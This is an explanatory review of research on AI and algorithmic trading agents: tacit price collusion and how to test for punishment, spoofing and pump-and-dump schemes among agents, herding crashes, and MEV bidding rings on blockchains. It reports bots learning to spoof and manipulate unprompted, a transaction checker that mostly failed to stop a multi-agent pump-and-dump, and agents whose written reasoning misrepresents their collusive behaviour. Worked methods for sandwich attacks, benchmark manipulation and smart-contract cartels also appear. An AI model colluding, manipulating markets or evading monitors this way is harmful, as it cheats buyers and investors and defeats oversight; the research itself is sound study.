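In their main test, they copy a running market, including the agents' histories and notes. In the copy, one agent cheats by cutting its price for a single period, and then both versions continue with the same random draws. Suppose both agents charge $1.81 and one cuts its price by 10%, to $1.63. If its rival charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges $1.81 in the original, the rival has matched the full cut, a response of $1 for each dollar cut.

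Even without punishing its rival, a firm that cares only about its current profit would cut its price by about 29 to 44 cents for each dollar its rival cuts, because its own best price falls when its rival's does. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only when it is larger than this and the cheating is unprofitable. In the trading market, a rival that does not punish would not change its orders at all.

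Three other tests guard against misreading the results. The first runs agents that have no reason to collude, such as a trader with no rival or a firm told to ignore future profits. If they reach the same prices, those prices are not evidence of a cartel. The second changes the units, for example by multiplying all costs and values by ten. Cartel prices would also rise tenfold, but an agent that always adds 50 cents to its cost would still add only 50 cents. The third uses agents already known to punish, to check that the method can detect them.

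The method caught most of them. Pricing agents running Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, were instructed to punish cheating by charging the competitive price for a period. They responded by $1.72 for each dollar of a price cut, and the cheater lost money. The method worked less well on traders that saw only the total of all orders and were instructed to punish suspicious totals. These traders reacted so often to random orders that the method detected no significant response to real cheating. It could therefore miss a price-trigger cartel in a noisy market.

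### Which agents punished

Q-learning bots gave opposite results in the two markets. In the pricing market, they cut their own price by $1.30 for every dollar a rival cut, and the rival lost money by cutting. They also cut their prices by about as much after a rival raised its price, so they were reacting to any break in the usual pattern.

In the main trading run, the Q-learning bots had moved 86% of the way from the competitive order size to the cartel's. But the rival never reacted to cheating, and a bot that cheated gained an extra 23% of one period's competitive profit. This fits the over-pruning that Dou and colleagues found. The restraint also disappeared when Tran and Yu had the bots update their estimates for every possible order after each trade. With less noise, rivals responded somewhat, but cheating was still profitable. These results do not disprove the price-trigger cartels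 that Dou and colleagues reported, which depended on having many investors who ignore information.

The nine untrained pricing models were Qwen3 in three sizes, Mistral-7B, Phi-4, OLMo-2-13B, OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models and GPT-5.2. Only GPT-5.2 punished rivals for cutting prices. Its agents matched a 10% cut almost exactly, and some had written themselves a rule to match a rival's cut without going lower. But they reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and their average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

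Tran and Yu then restarted one of the cartel-like sessions with the same history and written plan, but told the agents that only current profit counted. For each dollar one agent cut its price, the rival cut its own by about 40 cents, roughly what a self-interested agent would do if it weren't trying to punish the cut. The agents still had a written plan to match cuts, but they followed it only when future profits counted.

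The same audit weakens part of the earlier evidence about GPT-4. Fish and colleagues found that, under one prompt, a firm's price moved in the same direction as its rival's previous price, by about 10 cents for each dollar of change. Tran and Yu found a stronger link, 21 cents per dollar, among gpt-oss-20b agents that were told to ignore future profits and so had no reason to punish a rival for cutting its price. They did not test GPT-4, so its agents may still have been punishing rivals, but the correlation does not establish that they were.

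The untrained trading models earned no more than they would have under competition, so they had no cartel profits to protect. In 140 tests of traders that had no instructions to punish cheating, including some trained models, two showed a significant response to cheating, about as many as chance would produce.

### Cartel profits without a cartel

One trained trader shows how misleading profits can be. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, by having it trade against copies of itself. It learned to make its order exactly equal to the difference between the asset's value and the average, so it bought 1.46 units when the asset was worth 1.46 more than average.

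The formula for Kyle's market gives the profit from this habit. Doubling the noise halves the price impact, λ, to about 0.236. Two traders that each order one unit per unit of value then earn an average of

1 × (1 − 0.236 × 2) ≈ 0.53

per period. Competing traders would order more, about 1.41 units, and earn 0.47. The habit therefore earns 1.12 times the competitive profit, almost the same as a cartel's 1.125. With the original amount of noise, it would earn only about a quarter of the competitive profit. The trained model behaved the same way when it had no rival, and it did not respond to cheating. Its cartel-like profits came from a rule that happened to suit the market.

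An index based on order sizes has the same weakness. If two traders each order b units per unit of value and ignore the amount of noise, s, their score is

4 × (1 − √2 × b ÷ s),

where 0 is the competitive benchmark and 1 the cartel. With b at 0.88, the score is about −6 when s is 0.5, −1 when s is 1, and 1.5 when s is 2. Untrained Qwen3-8B traders scored −5.1, −1.2 and 1.4. They had barely changed their orders, yet they looked fiercely competitive in one market and more restrained than a cartel in another.

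The clearest comparison is between two pricing agents, both trained from Qwen3-0.6B. The first trained against a rival that always copied the agent's last price, and it learned that undercutting would soon cost it money. The second trained against a rival that kept undercutting the monopoly price, and this agent often learned to match the cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each agent with a copy of itself.

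| Pricing agent, paired with a copy | Profit index | Rival's response per dollar of a 10% cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a rival that copied its price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Trained against a rival that cheated | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |

Both pairs charged about $2, twice their cost, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The agent trained against a copying rival had learned to avoid punishment but did not punish others, so any rival could have gained by undercutting it. The agent trained against a cheating rival did punish undercutting. An observer could not have used prices and profits to distinguish the two pairs until one firm cut its price.

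The table shows one training run per agent. Across nine runs against the cheating rival, the copies punished effectively in four, but only narrowly in two of those. Even in one pair that punished effectively, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other into a price war. In all nine runs, the agents failed to learn to start the costly price war that would have deterred the cheating rival, even though it would have been profitable. Matching only requires copying a price shown in the prompt, while a price war requires choosing a price that isn't there. The agents tried this at most 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to cheating.

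This kind of cartel could arise without anyone intending to collude. A deployer might train an agent to cope with rivals that undercut it, and a competitor might deploy the same model. The two agents could then keep prices high by matching each other's cuts.

### Why punishment matters if buyers pay the same

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that researchers should measure prices, because high prices harm buyers whatever reasoning produced them. They are right about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. A better model or a more aggressive competitor can bring prices down if they are high because agents misread the market, but a competitor has much less reason to cut prices when agents punish anyone who undercuts them.

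Keppo and colleagues used agents running DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, and checked their main findings with GPT-5-mini. Two identical agents with long time horizons set prices 22% above the competitive level. This figure fell to 10% when one agent prioritised immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a language-model agent with a Q-learning bot reduced it to 2% or 8%, depending on whether the bot was still learning.

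Agents built on models of different sizes still coordinated. One with 32 billion parameters and another with 14 billion reached prices 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Markets where every deployer rents the same model may be at greater risk than markets with a mix of learning methods, but varying model size offers little protection.

The markup over the competitive price rose when the number of sellers went from two to three, then fell as more were added. Three agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, four charged 11% more and five charged 3% more. The initial rise may have occurred because a cartel of three has more room to raise prices. In the version of the pricing game in Lee and Park's *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two firms and 46% above it with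 three. Keppo and colleagues did not run a forced-cheating test like Tran and Yu's, so their results show which conditions keep prices high but not how much of the increase depends on punishment.

### Does written reasoning give collusion away?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which a Q-learning bot cannot do. An investigator could read that reasoning to detect collusion if it were a reliable guide to the model's behaviour. Lee and Park tested its reliability using nine models, including GPT-5, which set prices for 300 rounds in markets of two or three firms.

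For the two-firm markets, the researchers had another model list every claim of cause and effect in the agents' reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects mine". They used statistical tests to find such links in the agents' behaviour, and compared the two lists. If the reasoning contained four links and the behaviour three, with two in common, the overlap would be two of five distinct links, or 0.4. For three-firm markets, they compared the rivals each agent mentioned with the rivals whose past prices helped to predict its own. They also checked whether agents that claimed to be competing or cooperating set prices to match.

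GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best in the three-firm markets, yet it kept prices above the competitive level with both two and three firms. The most collusive model openly stated that it aimed to cooperate, but it explained poorly what drove its prices.

Lee and Park's conclusion that monitoring written reasoning cannot be the only safeguard is well supported. Their subtitle makes the stronger claim that such monitoring cannot detect collusion, but the most collusive model's written reasoning included cooperative intentions that a monitor could have found. Lee and Park also measure collusion by profits, so some of the models they count as collusive may have set high prices without punishing anyone.

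Written reasoning can also produce false alarms. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, but other models mentioned them in up to 16% of their responses without retaliating.

When traders running on Qwen3-8B could message each other, about four in five of the messages assessed by a second model proposed acting together. But none threatened to punish a rival, and no trader responded to cheating. The messages proposed larger orders far more often than smaller ones, although a cartel of informed traders needs smaller orders. By agreeing to buy at the same time, the traders pushed up the price they paid. They lost money on average, so a search for the word "coordinate" would have flagged some of the least successful traders in the study.

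### Newer models

The newest trading model in Tran and Yu's audit, an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5, traded almost exactly at the competitive benchmark. They used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, only to check how another model had labelled the traders' notes. They did not test agents built on leading commercial models from companies other than OpenAI, or agents with outside tools. The models they trained themselves had at most four billion parameters, and larger ones may learn strategies that these did not.

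More capable models do not consistently collude more or less than less capable ones. GPT-5.2 punished cheating in the pricing game, but gpt-oss-20b did not, even when it had as much room to reason. In Struski and colleagues' auctions, GPT-5.4-mini came closer to the competitive outcome than the larger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.2 could also keep long-term plans in files, and Tran and Yu could not separate the effect of the files from that of the model. They did not test GPT-5.5 in the pricing game, and their GPT-5.5 traders had only a 60-word note and a low reasoning setting.

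## When do trading bots manipulate prices?

A trading bot may manipulate prices because a person programmed it to, because it learned by trial and error that manipulation is profitable, or because other agents drew it into a scheme. The evidence that bots can learn to manipulate comes from simulations and mathematical models, where manipulation was profitable because other traders reacted to signals the bot could fake. Bots that run the same language model can also crash a price by selling at the same time, without any scheme.

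### Four ways to fake a price

Spoofing means placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. In wash trading, one owner trades with themselves through two or more accounts to make an asset look actively traded. In a pump-and-dump, the organisers buy an asset, promote it with false or exaggerated claims, and sell to the people who believed them. Benchmark manipulation means trading in a small market to shift a reference price that determines the payout on a larger position. On blockchains, people usually call this oracle manipulation, because services called oracles supply prices to smart contracts.

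Benchmark manipulation can be very cheap. For example, a contract might pay its holder based on the value of 1,000 ETH at the price in the pool described earlier, which holds 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC. If the holder buys ETH from the pool with 10,000 USDC, the pool's price rises from 2,000 to 2,205 USDC, and the contract gains about $205,000 in value. If nobody else trades in between, the holder can sell the ETH back and lose only about $60 in fees. A contract that averaged prices over time or across several exchanges would be harder to manipulate.

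Spoofing, by contrast, needs an order book, because a pool that sets its price by formula has no standing offers to fake.

### When a person programs the scheme

A bot that follows fixed rules can carry out any of these schemes. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, programmed such a bot for a simulated stock market. It buys shares, places bids just below the best bid, and waits for other traders to raise their bids in response to the apparent demand. It keeps moving its bids so they stay close to the market but unfilled. Then it sells the shares and cancels the bids.

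The person behind such a bot can weigh the profit against the risk of a fine. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, worked out the most profitable strategy for a spoofer who does this. The higher the fine, the less the strategy relies on spoofing, and a large enough expected fine makes it best not to spoof at all (Cartea, 2020). Fines don't affect what a learning bot does unless its deployer builds them into its rewards.

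### Bots that learn to spoof

Byrd next replaced the programmed spoofer with a Q-learning bot, which was rewarded with its trading profit minus a small cost per order. The bot could buy immediately, place a bid slightly below the market, refresh or cancel its bids, sell, or do nothing. None of these actions is improper on its own. The market also had 1,000 traders that ignored the order book and ten fast traders that used it to predict short-term price moves.

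To measure spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise it in sequences of twenty orders and cancellations. The network outputs a score from 0 to 1.

| Bot | Average daily profit | Spoofing score | Average result for order-book readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to trade honestly | $517 | 0.00 | −$1,654 |
| Programmed to spoof | $48,627 | 0.84 | −$158,853 |
| Learning, with no bids to place or cancel | $405 | 0.00 | −$1,776 |
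| Learning, with every action | $61,764 | 0.76 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, with smaller rewards for spoofing | $19,987 | 0.07 | −$86,130 |
| Learning, with spoofing made a less likely choice | $21,871 | 0.04 | −$83,964 |

The unrestricted bot learned to spoof without instruction. Its profits came mainly from traders that read the order book, while those that ignored the book did slightly better than before. The bot occasionally had very large losses, probably when someone accepted one of its fake bids.

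Taking away the bot's ability to place and cancel bids ended the spoofing and nearly all of the profit. The two bots that used the detector during training kept about a third of the profit with low spoofing scores, which Byrd counts as a success. But they still earned about forty times as much as the honest bot, and the order-book readers still lost more than $80,000 a day. The bots may have misled those traders in ways the detector missed. Byrd acknowledges that such training can prevent only the behaviour the detector recognises.

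Byrd's traders were invented, so it matters whether real order books offer the same temptation. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, looked for it in Nasdaq data. They measure the tilt of an order book as

(shares bid for − shares offered) ÷ (shares bid for + shares offered),

counting only orders at the best prices. A book with 300 shares on each side scores zero. A fake bid for another 600 raises the score to 0.5, and anything above one third counts as buy-heavy.

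Real traders respond to the tilt. In April 2023, they bought about 33 Apple shares a second at the asking price when the book was buy-heavy, about 20 when it was neutral and about 9 when it was sell-heavy (calculated by multiplying the average number of purchases by their average size). A seller who could fake a buy-heavy book would therefore expect to sell sooner.

Cartea and colleagues then asked what a market maker's bot would do if it found the most profitable strategy. The bot could place a large order on one side of the book and follow it with an order on the other, although they gave it no action called spoofing. In every stock they examined, this sequence was the best choice at some level of risk tolerance. The bot spoofed more often when the market maker was more willing to hold unsold stock, because an accidental purchase mattered less. A narrower gap between the bid and the offer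 made spoofing less attractive, and with no gap spoofing was never profitable.

These results apply to any learning method that finds the best strategy, but a real bot might not find it. The model also bases traders' reactions on ordinary trading, but in practice traders might learn to ignore a bot that kept cancelling large orders.

Sometimes the bot stood to gain if its large order filled, because it could quickly resell the shares at a profit. In a later version of the model, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) therefore uses "spoofing" only for cases where the market maker is better off if the order does not fill. The distinction matters because US commodities law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, although both kinds of order mislead other traders in the same way.

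Two such bots can also work together. When two market makers' bots learned while trading in the same market, one began to exploit the false impression that the other's orders created. This combines manipulation with something close to tacit collusion, since no one told the bots to cooperate.

### Moving traders with posts and price trends

A bot can also mislead traders through social media posts. In Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a learning bot chose how many shares to trade at each step, along with a number from −1 to 1. A language model then wrote a social media post whose mood matched the number, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A second trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts it read. The first bot's only goal was to maximise its rewards, and it was not told what the number did.

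In trials on replayed Nasdaq orders for nine securities, the bot's average profit rose from about $533 to $803 a day when the second trader could see its posts. Byrd concludes that the bot learned to use the posts to move the price in its favour. The evidence is weaker than the 50% increase suggests, because profits varied widely. If the 180 trials in each condition were independent, the increase would be only about 1.4 times its standard error. The second trader lost only about $2 more a day when it could see the posts, so nearly all of the bot's gain must have come from the replayed orders or from chance.

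Bots may be able to manipulate prices without posts if some traders buy whatever has been rising. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes follow-up work with Dou and Ji on Q-learning bots that can plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, the bots bought together until the price overshot that value, then sold to the traders who had followed the trend. They did not communicate, and the simpler Q-learning bots from the earlier experiments did not behave this way. Goldstein calls this coordinated manipulation. But all the trades were real, unlike a spoofer's orders, so that label depends on treating the inflated price itself as false.

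Goldstein also argues that such simulations should carry over well to real markets because bots don't distinguish between the two. But a bot trained against simulated trend-followers will make money from real ones only if the real ones behave like the simulated ones.

### Agents drawn into a scheme

An agent can also take part in a manipulation that others organise. According to *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), Byrd's *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025) examined how a learning trader could use a language model to influence the traders it deals with. Li and colleagues instead asked whether a safety check on each transaction would stop a scheme spread across several agents.

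In one experiment, ten agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, were put on a simulated exchange where they could send messages and create tokens. A wealthy agent had instructions to launch a token, recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan its exit. The promoter had instructions to buy early, stir up enthusiasm and sell first. Three agents played small investors and were told to trust confident messages and rising prices. The experiment shows how a pump-and-dump can unfold among agents, but not whether they would invent one or fall for one without such instructions.

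In four of the eight runs, a second language model checked every financial request before it reached the exchange. The checker could allow, flag or block a request, but flagged requests still went through. It saw the agent's own notes and up to five of the agent's recent messages, but no messages from other agents.

One run followed a token called MOON:

1. The wealthy agent created the token, kept 35 million units and privately asked the promoter for "community momentum".
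2. The promoter bought some and publicly predicted that the price would rise three- to fivefold. Privately, it planned when to sell. A small investor bought 1.8 million tokens, citing the promoter's prediction.
3. The organisers announced that they had sold tokens, but the checker had blocked both sales. The small investor sold half of its holding.
4. Much later, the checker blocked four more attempts by the wealthy agent to sell. It only flagged the fifth, and by the end of that round the agent's 35 million tokens were gone.

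Each request could have looked like ordinary business, since people create, buy and sell tokens all the time. Only someone who could connect the private messages, the public promises and the sales could see the scheme. The logs don't prove that the fifth request emptied the account, and Li and colleagues do not claim that anyone lost money. The small investor had more cash after selling half its tokens than before it bought them.

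Across the four runs, the checker labelled 2,878 of 5,435 requests as suspicious but blocked only 503. It blocked 46% of the requests it labelled pump-and-dump, 11% of those it labelled coordinated manipulation and 4% of those it labelled wash trading. These percentages do not measure the checker's accuracy, because it supplied both the labels and the verdicts. A checker with access to every agent's messages might have done better, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

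### Moving the price by trading alike

Agents can also move a price together when nobody has organised anything. Suppose that 400 agents each buy or sell one share. If they decide independently, most of the purchases and sales cancel out, and the difference is typically about 20 shares. If they all make the same decision, it is 400. In general, the typical difference is

√(n × (1 + (n − 1) × c)),

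where n is the number of agents and c is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. A correlation of only 0.1 gives about 128 shares, more than six times the independent figure.

Agents that run the same model on the same news are likely to make correlated decisions. They may also share habits. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that language-model traders strongly expect recent price trends to continue, and that they act on their expectations more consistently than people do. Using different models may not reduce this correlation much. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites research in which ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, and another study in which more capable models behaved more alike.

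Wang and Saxena tested how far AI models could move a market by reacting the same way to news. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a position in a stock. All three sold everything after one fake headline. The models also sold everything after reading the false press release that, in 2000, wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, a US technology company, within 16 minutes.

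The researchers then built a simulated market of agents that made the same decisions as the models. With 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the price in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and the orders arrived at almost the same time. US exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far too fast, but the simulated version of this rule never paused trading in 300 headline runs.

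In another test, without fake news, the researchers simulated a crash as large as the one that briefly hit US markets in 2010 and added 400 agents that sold when prices fell. The price dropped by 17.3%, compared with 9.2% without those agents. Two controls prevented the extra damage in both tests: an automatic halt that did not wait for a language model to respond, and a fixed limit on losses that the model could not override.

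The figure of 400 is a poor guide to real markets, because the damage depends on how much the agents hold and how many other traders are ready to buy. The controls may also be more common than the study suggests. Wang and Saxena found no loss limits outside the model in the published code of seven academic trading systems, but none of that code could place real orders, and a firm that added that ability could also add limits.

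### When herding becomes manipulation

The agents that deepened the simulated crash were neither colluding nor manipulating the price. They did not restrain their selling as members of a cartel would, and each got a worse price because the others were selling too. They also did not create a false impression. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (2024) quotes Pirrong's definition of manipulation as "intentional conduct that causes market prices to diverge from their competitive level". Even a large crash does not meet that definition if nobody intended it.

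The fake headline is different because someone could write it to profit from the agents' reaction. Suppose a person borrows 10,000 shares, sells them at $100 each, posts the headline, and buys the shares back at $90 after the agents have sold, making $100,000. That person has manipulated the price, even though the agents' sales were all genuine. The agents' deployers are among the victims, and punishing them because their agents sold at the same time would miss the person responsible.

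Someone who knows that the agents sell when prices fall could do without the headline, since a burst of sales might be enough to make them sell. The manipulator could then buy back at a lower price. A platform's designers could go further by choosing what its agents see. The earlier trial showed that a list of top-performing assets can steer hundreds of agents towards the same purchase. Designers who bought an asset and then put it on the list to raise its price would be running a pump-and-dump scheme that targets trading agents.

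Simply predicting what the agents will do is not manipulation. A trader who notices that they all buy on Monday mornings and buys on Sunday night has not faked anything, even if the agents pay more as a result. To tell prediction from manipulation, an investigator would have to find out who created the signal the agents followed and what that person had bought or sold beforehand.

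## How can bots collude on decentralised exchanges?

Bots on decentralised exchanges can collude by holding down their bids for a place in the next block. Competitive bidding takes most of a bot operator's profit, so a group that kept its bids low would keep that money. Blockchains make parts of this easier, because anyone can look up completed trades and a smart contract can hold members' deposits. They also make it harder, because outsiders can join the bidding at any time and one owner can use many addresses. Researchers have documented private payments, dominant firms and wash trading, but there appears to be no confirmed case of bots learning to collude on a real blockchain. The closest evidence is a 2019 study of bots that came to raise their bids by little more than the minimum.

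### From wallet to block

To buy ETH from a pool, a person uses a wallet or another app, which writes and signs the transaction. The app then sends it to a service that forwards it to block producers. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) traces this path on six blockchains. On Ethereum, a public transaction waits in the mempool, a store of pending transactions that anyone can read, and searchers' bots scan the mempool for orders they could profit from by trading just before or after them. A private transaction goes straight to block builders, so other traders should not see it until it is in a block.

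Three groups can earn MEV along the way:

- **Searchers** send builders bundles of transactions in a fixed order, with a bid attached. A searcher keeps whatever its bundle earns beyond the bid.
- **Builders** assemble the most valuable block they can and bid to have it added to the blockchain. A builder keeps the searchers' bids and users' fees, minus its own bid.
- **Validators**, who maintain the blockchain, take turns proposing the next block. The validator whose turn it is normally accepts the highest bid from a builder.

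### A sandwich in the ETH pool

In a sandwich attack, a bot buys just before someone else's purchase and sells just after it. For example, a victim might want to buy ETH with 10,000 USDC from the earlier pool of 100 ETH and 200,000 USDC, again without fees.

| Step | USDC in the pool | ETH in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200,000 | 100.00 | |
| Bot buys with 10,000 USDC | 210,000 | 95.24 | Bot gets 4.76 ETH |
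| Victim buys with 10,000 USDC | 220,000 | 90.91 | Victim gets 4.33 ETH |
| Bot sells its 4.76 ETH | 209,050 | 95.67 | Bot gets 10,950 USDC |

The bot makes 950 USDC. The victim pays an average of 2,310 USDC per ETH instead of 2,100.

Victims can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept. If this victim had refused to accept less than 99% of the expected 4.76 ETH, the bot could have spent only about 1,030 USDC buying ETH beforehand and would have made about 105 USDC.

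### Who gets the 950 USDC

Several searchers' bots can spot the same victim, but only one can take the place directly in front, so they bid against each other for it. The more bots compete, the closer the winning bid gets to 950 USDC. *Open vs. Sealed* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.2 million MEV transactions on Ethereum from September 2024 to August 2025 and found that sandwich searchers paid an average of 95% of the value they extracted. At that rate, the winner here would pay 902.50 USDC and keep 47.50.

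Suppose that only two searchers are bidding and both offer 50. If the builder picks one at random, the winner keeps 900, so each earns an average of 450 per opportunity. A searcher that bids 51 instead gets 899 for certain. If its rival then competes until no profit is left, the cheat loses an average of 450 on every later opportunity. This threat deters cheating if the discount factor is at least about 0.5. In a ring of n searchers, each member's average share is 900 ÷ n and the threshold rises to about 1 − 1 ÷ n, or 0.9 for a ring of ten. Searchers can easily meet even the higher threshold when the next opportunity is only minutes away.

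The victim gets 4.33 ETH whatever the searchers bid, so the ring's extra profit comes from the builder and the validator. But a ring would hurt ordinary users in an order-flow auction, a service that shows their transactions to searchers who bid to trade immediately afterwards. The service rejects sandwiches and returns part of the winner's payment to the user, so lower bids mean smaller refunds.

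Bids matter more on a pool than order sizes, which the bots in the earlier simulations held down. Buying less can be profitable when all orders fill at one price, but a pool fills orders one after another. In the earlier example of a pool whose price lagged behind other exchanges, the first buyer could take the whole $500 profit. If it bought less, it would leave the rest to the next buyer.

A ring could also lose its trade to the builder. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026) models a builder that sees the searchers' bids and transactions and can replace the winning transaction with its own. A builder offered 50 USDC for a trade worth 950 has a strong reason to do that. A searcher could also collude with the block's proposer instead of with rivals. In the model in *Censorship Resistance in On-Chain Auctions* (2023), one bidder pays the proposer to leave competing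 bids out of the block. The bidder gains far more than the proposer, but the proposer could charge much more if many bidders wanted the same favour.

### Visible trades and binding contracts

Cheating is easier to spot on a blockchain than in Kyle's market, because each completed trade is public, along with its size and the address behind it. If two bots had agreed to buy 3,000 tokens each and one bought 4,500, the other could find out as soon as the trades were in a block. In a 2019 paper, *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*, Cong and He argued that smart contracts can help new firms enter a market, but that the information a blockchain distributes may also help firms collude.

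Smart contracts can also replace trust between cartel members. Lehar and Parlour (2023), in *Battle of the Bots*, point out that traders on a blockchain can make a sequence of trades conditional on each other, which makes a commitment credible. A cartel of ten searchers, for example, could complete all its sandwiches through a shared contract that pays the builder 50 USDC and divides the remaining 900 USDC equally. The member who found the victim could not keep all the profit, because the final sale and the division would happen in the same transaction. Each member could also deposit $10,000 and forfeit it if anyone proved that the member's address had paid a builder more than 50 USDC.

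Such a contract binds only addresses, not their owners, so a member can create a new address, bid 51 and keep 899 without losing the deposit. The other members cannot tell this cheat from a newcomer, so a new address creates the same sort of confusion as noise in Kyle's market. They could bid aggressively against every unfamiliar address, but they would then give up the cartel's profit whenever a real outsider appeared. The contract would also be a written agreement that anyone could read, including investigators.

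Outsiders are a serious threat to collusion because anyone can search for MEV without permission. They may not even need their own money, because they can use flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within one transaction. Lehar and Parlour counted 51,418 flash loans between December 2019 and March 2021, averaging about $1.9 million. A flash loan can fund an arbitrage trade, which buys in one pool and sells in another within a single transaction, but it can't fund a sandwich, because the victim's transaction comes between the bot's purchase and its sale.

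However, free entry has not made searchers evenly matched. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (Sarenche and Liu, 2026) cites research on arbitrage between decentralised and company-run exchanges, in which eleven searchers accounted for more than 80% of the identified volume and the largest two for 49.2%. Searchers need speed, good software and sometimes private information, so a small group with those advantages could keep bids low for longer than one would expect from free entry alone.

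Private order channels both help and hinder a ring of colluding bots. Outsiders can't bid on an order they don't see, which helps members with access to the channel. But members can't see each other's losing bids, and they learn of a winning trade only when the block appears.

A large number of addresses doesn't guarantee competition, because one owner may control many of them. Sarenche and Liu find that in an ordinary auction with a single winner, a bidder gains nothing by submitting copies of its own trade. But if an auction shared its rewards among several bidders, one owner could pose as several to collect more than one share. Sarenche and Liu propose limits on the rewards that would make both this and deals between searchers and validators unprofitable.

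### What payments reveal

The amount a searcher pays for its place in a block is the most direct evidence about a bidding ring, but some payments are hard to find. Lehar and Parlour studied about 1.08 billion Ethereum transactions from the period before builders and validators replaced miners in producing blocks. Miners normally put the transactions with the highest fees first, so a block in a different order could indicate a private deal. On some days in May and June 2021, more than 80% of blocks were out of fee order.

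The researchers then looked among the first 15 transactions in each block for bots that paid no ordinary fee and instead sent money directly to the miner. The usual data services did not show these transfers, so Lehar and Parlour replayed old transactions to find them. From April 2021, the payments averaged about $1.07 million a day. Roughly three quarters came from what they call good bots, such as those that bring a pool's price back into line with other markets. The researchers identified front-running bots, which they call bad, mainly by a pattern of three transactions.

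One sandwich bot made 3,293 MEV transactions between March and June 2021 and paid about $2.07 million to 20 different miners. In one sandwich that Lehar and Parlour traced, it made about $164 and gave half to the miner. This shows that bots and miners had a working system for sharing profits, but not that rival bots held back from competing, because a bot with no serious rivals could also have kept half.

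In Adadurov and colleagues' later data, the share that searchers paid away varied by type of trade. They paid away 95% for sandwiches, 76% for trades placed just after another person's, 68% for liquidations (which repay a risky loan in return for its collateral) and 67% for other arbitrage. The figure for sandwiches makes a successful ring unlikely there. The lower figures could reflect rings, but Adadurov and colleagues, who work for the company nuconstruct, attribute them to the specialised equipment that those trades require. Their data include what the winners paid but not what the losers offered, so they cannot be used to tell whether rivals held back or there were no rivals.

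Heimbach and colleagues provide the newest and broadest measurements, covering July 2023 to June 2026. They counted sandwiches against transactions that were meant to have some protection from front-running. To find them, they looked for an address that bought and then sold almost the same amount in the same pool, with someone else's purchase in between. To exclude busy traders who matched this pattern by accident, they kept only bots that made at least 100 sandwiches, profited from at least 60% of them, and did at least a quarter of their trading through sandwiches.

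| Blockchain | Sandwiches | Bots | Profit before fees | Share paid in fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28,042,725 | 8,631 | $383.4 million | 10.0% |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $901,069 | 28.7% |
| Ethereum, private transactions only | 30,607 | 7 | $622,358 | 59.1% |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $3,031 | 20.3% |

They found no persistent sandwich bots on the other two blockchains, Arbitrum and Monad.

Thousands of bots on Solana kept 90% of their profit, more likely because many of them had little competition for their victims than because they formed an enormous bidding ring. Solana has no public mempool, so a bot needs some other way to learn of a pending trade. In the first half of the period, a disproportionate share of the sandwiches involved a small group of validators. From 2025, the victims were increasingly users of particular apps. Heimbach and colleagues take this as evidence that pending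 trades were exposed first through validators and later through apps. If someone deliberately passed the trades to a bot, that would be coordination between an insider and a searcher, but it would not require agreement between searchers.

The count of 8,631 bots is also uncertain, because each Solana bot in the study is a wallet and one person can have several wallets. Some attackers on Solana bought tokens with one wallet, moved them to another and sold them from there.

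### Builders that might not compete

Builders may find it easier to collude than searchers. Searchers on Ethereum submit sealed bids, while builders bid in an open auction with rising prices. Adadurov and colleagues note that bidders in open auctions can coordinate by watching when others drop out. There are also few large builders. One of them, Titan, built around half of Ethereum's blocks in May 2026, according to Sarenche and Liu. Newcomers struggle to enter because searchers prefer builders with a large market share. Research cited in *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (2024) found that new builders have to subsidise their entry unless they run their own searchers.

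Concentration is still poor evidence of a cartel. In the simulations in *To Compete or to Collude*, builders had the most reason to collude under conditions that would otherwise keep the market decentralised. A builder with better access to private transactions could refuse to collude and dominate the market. One firm's large market share may therefore mean that it doesn't need partners. Profit margins are not clear evidence of a cartel either. Adadurov and colleagues cite research in which the top three builders won most blocks, but their margins ranged from slightly below zero to just over 5% of a block's value.

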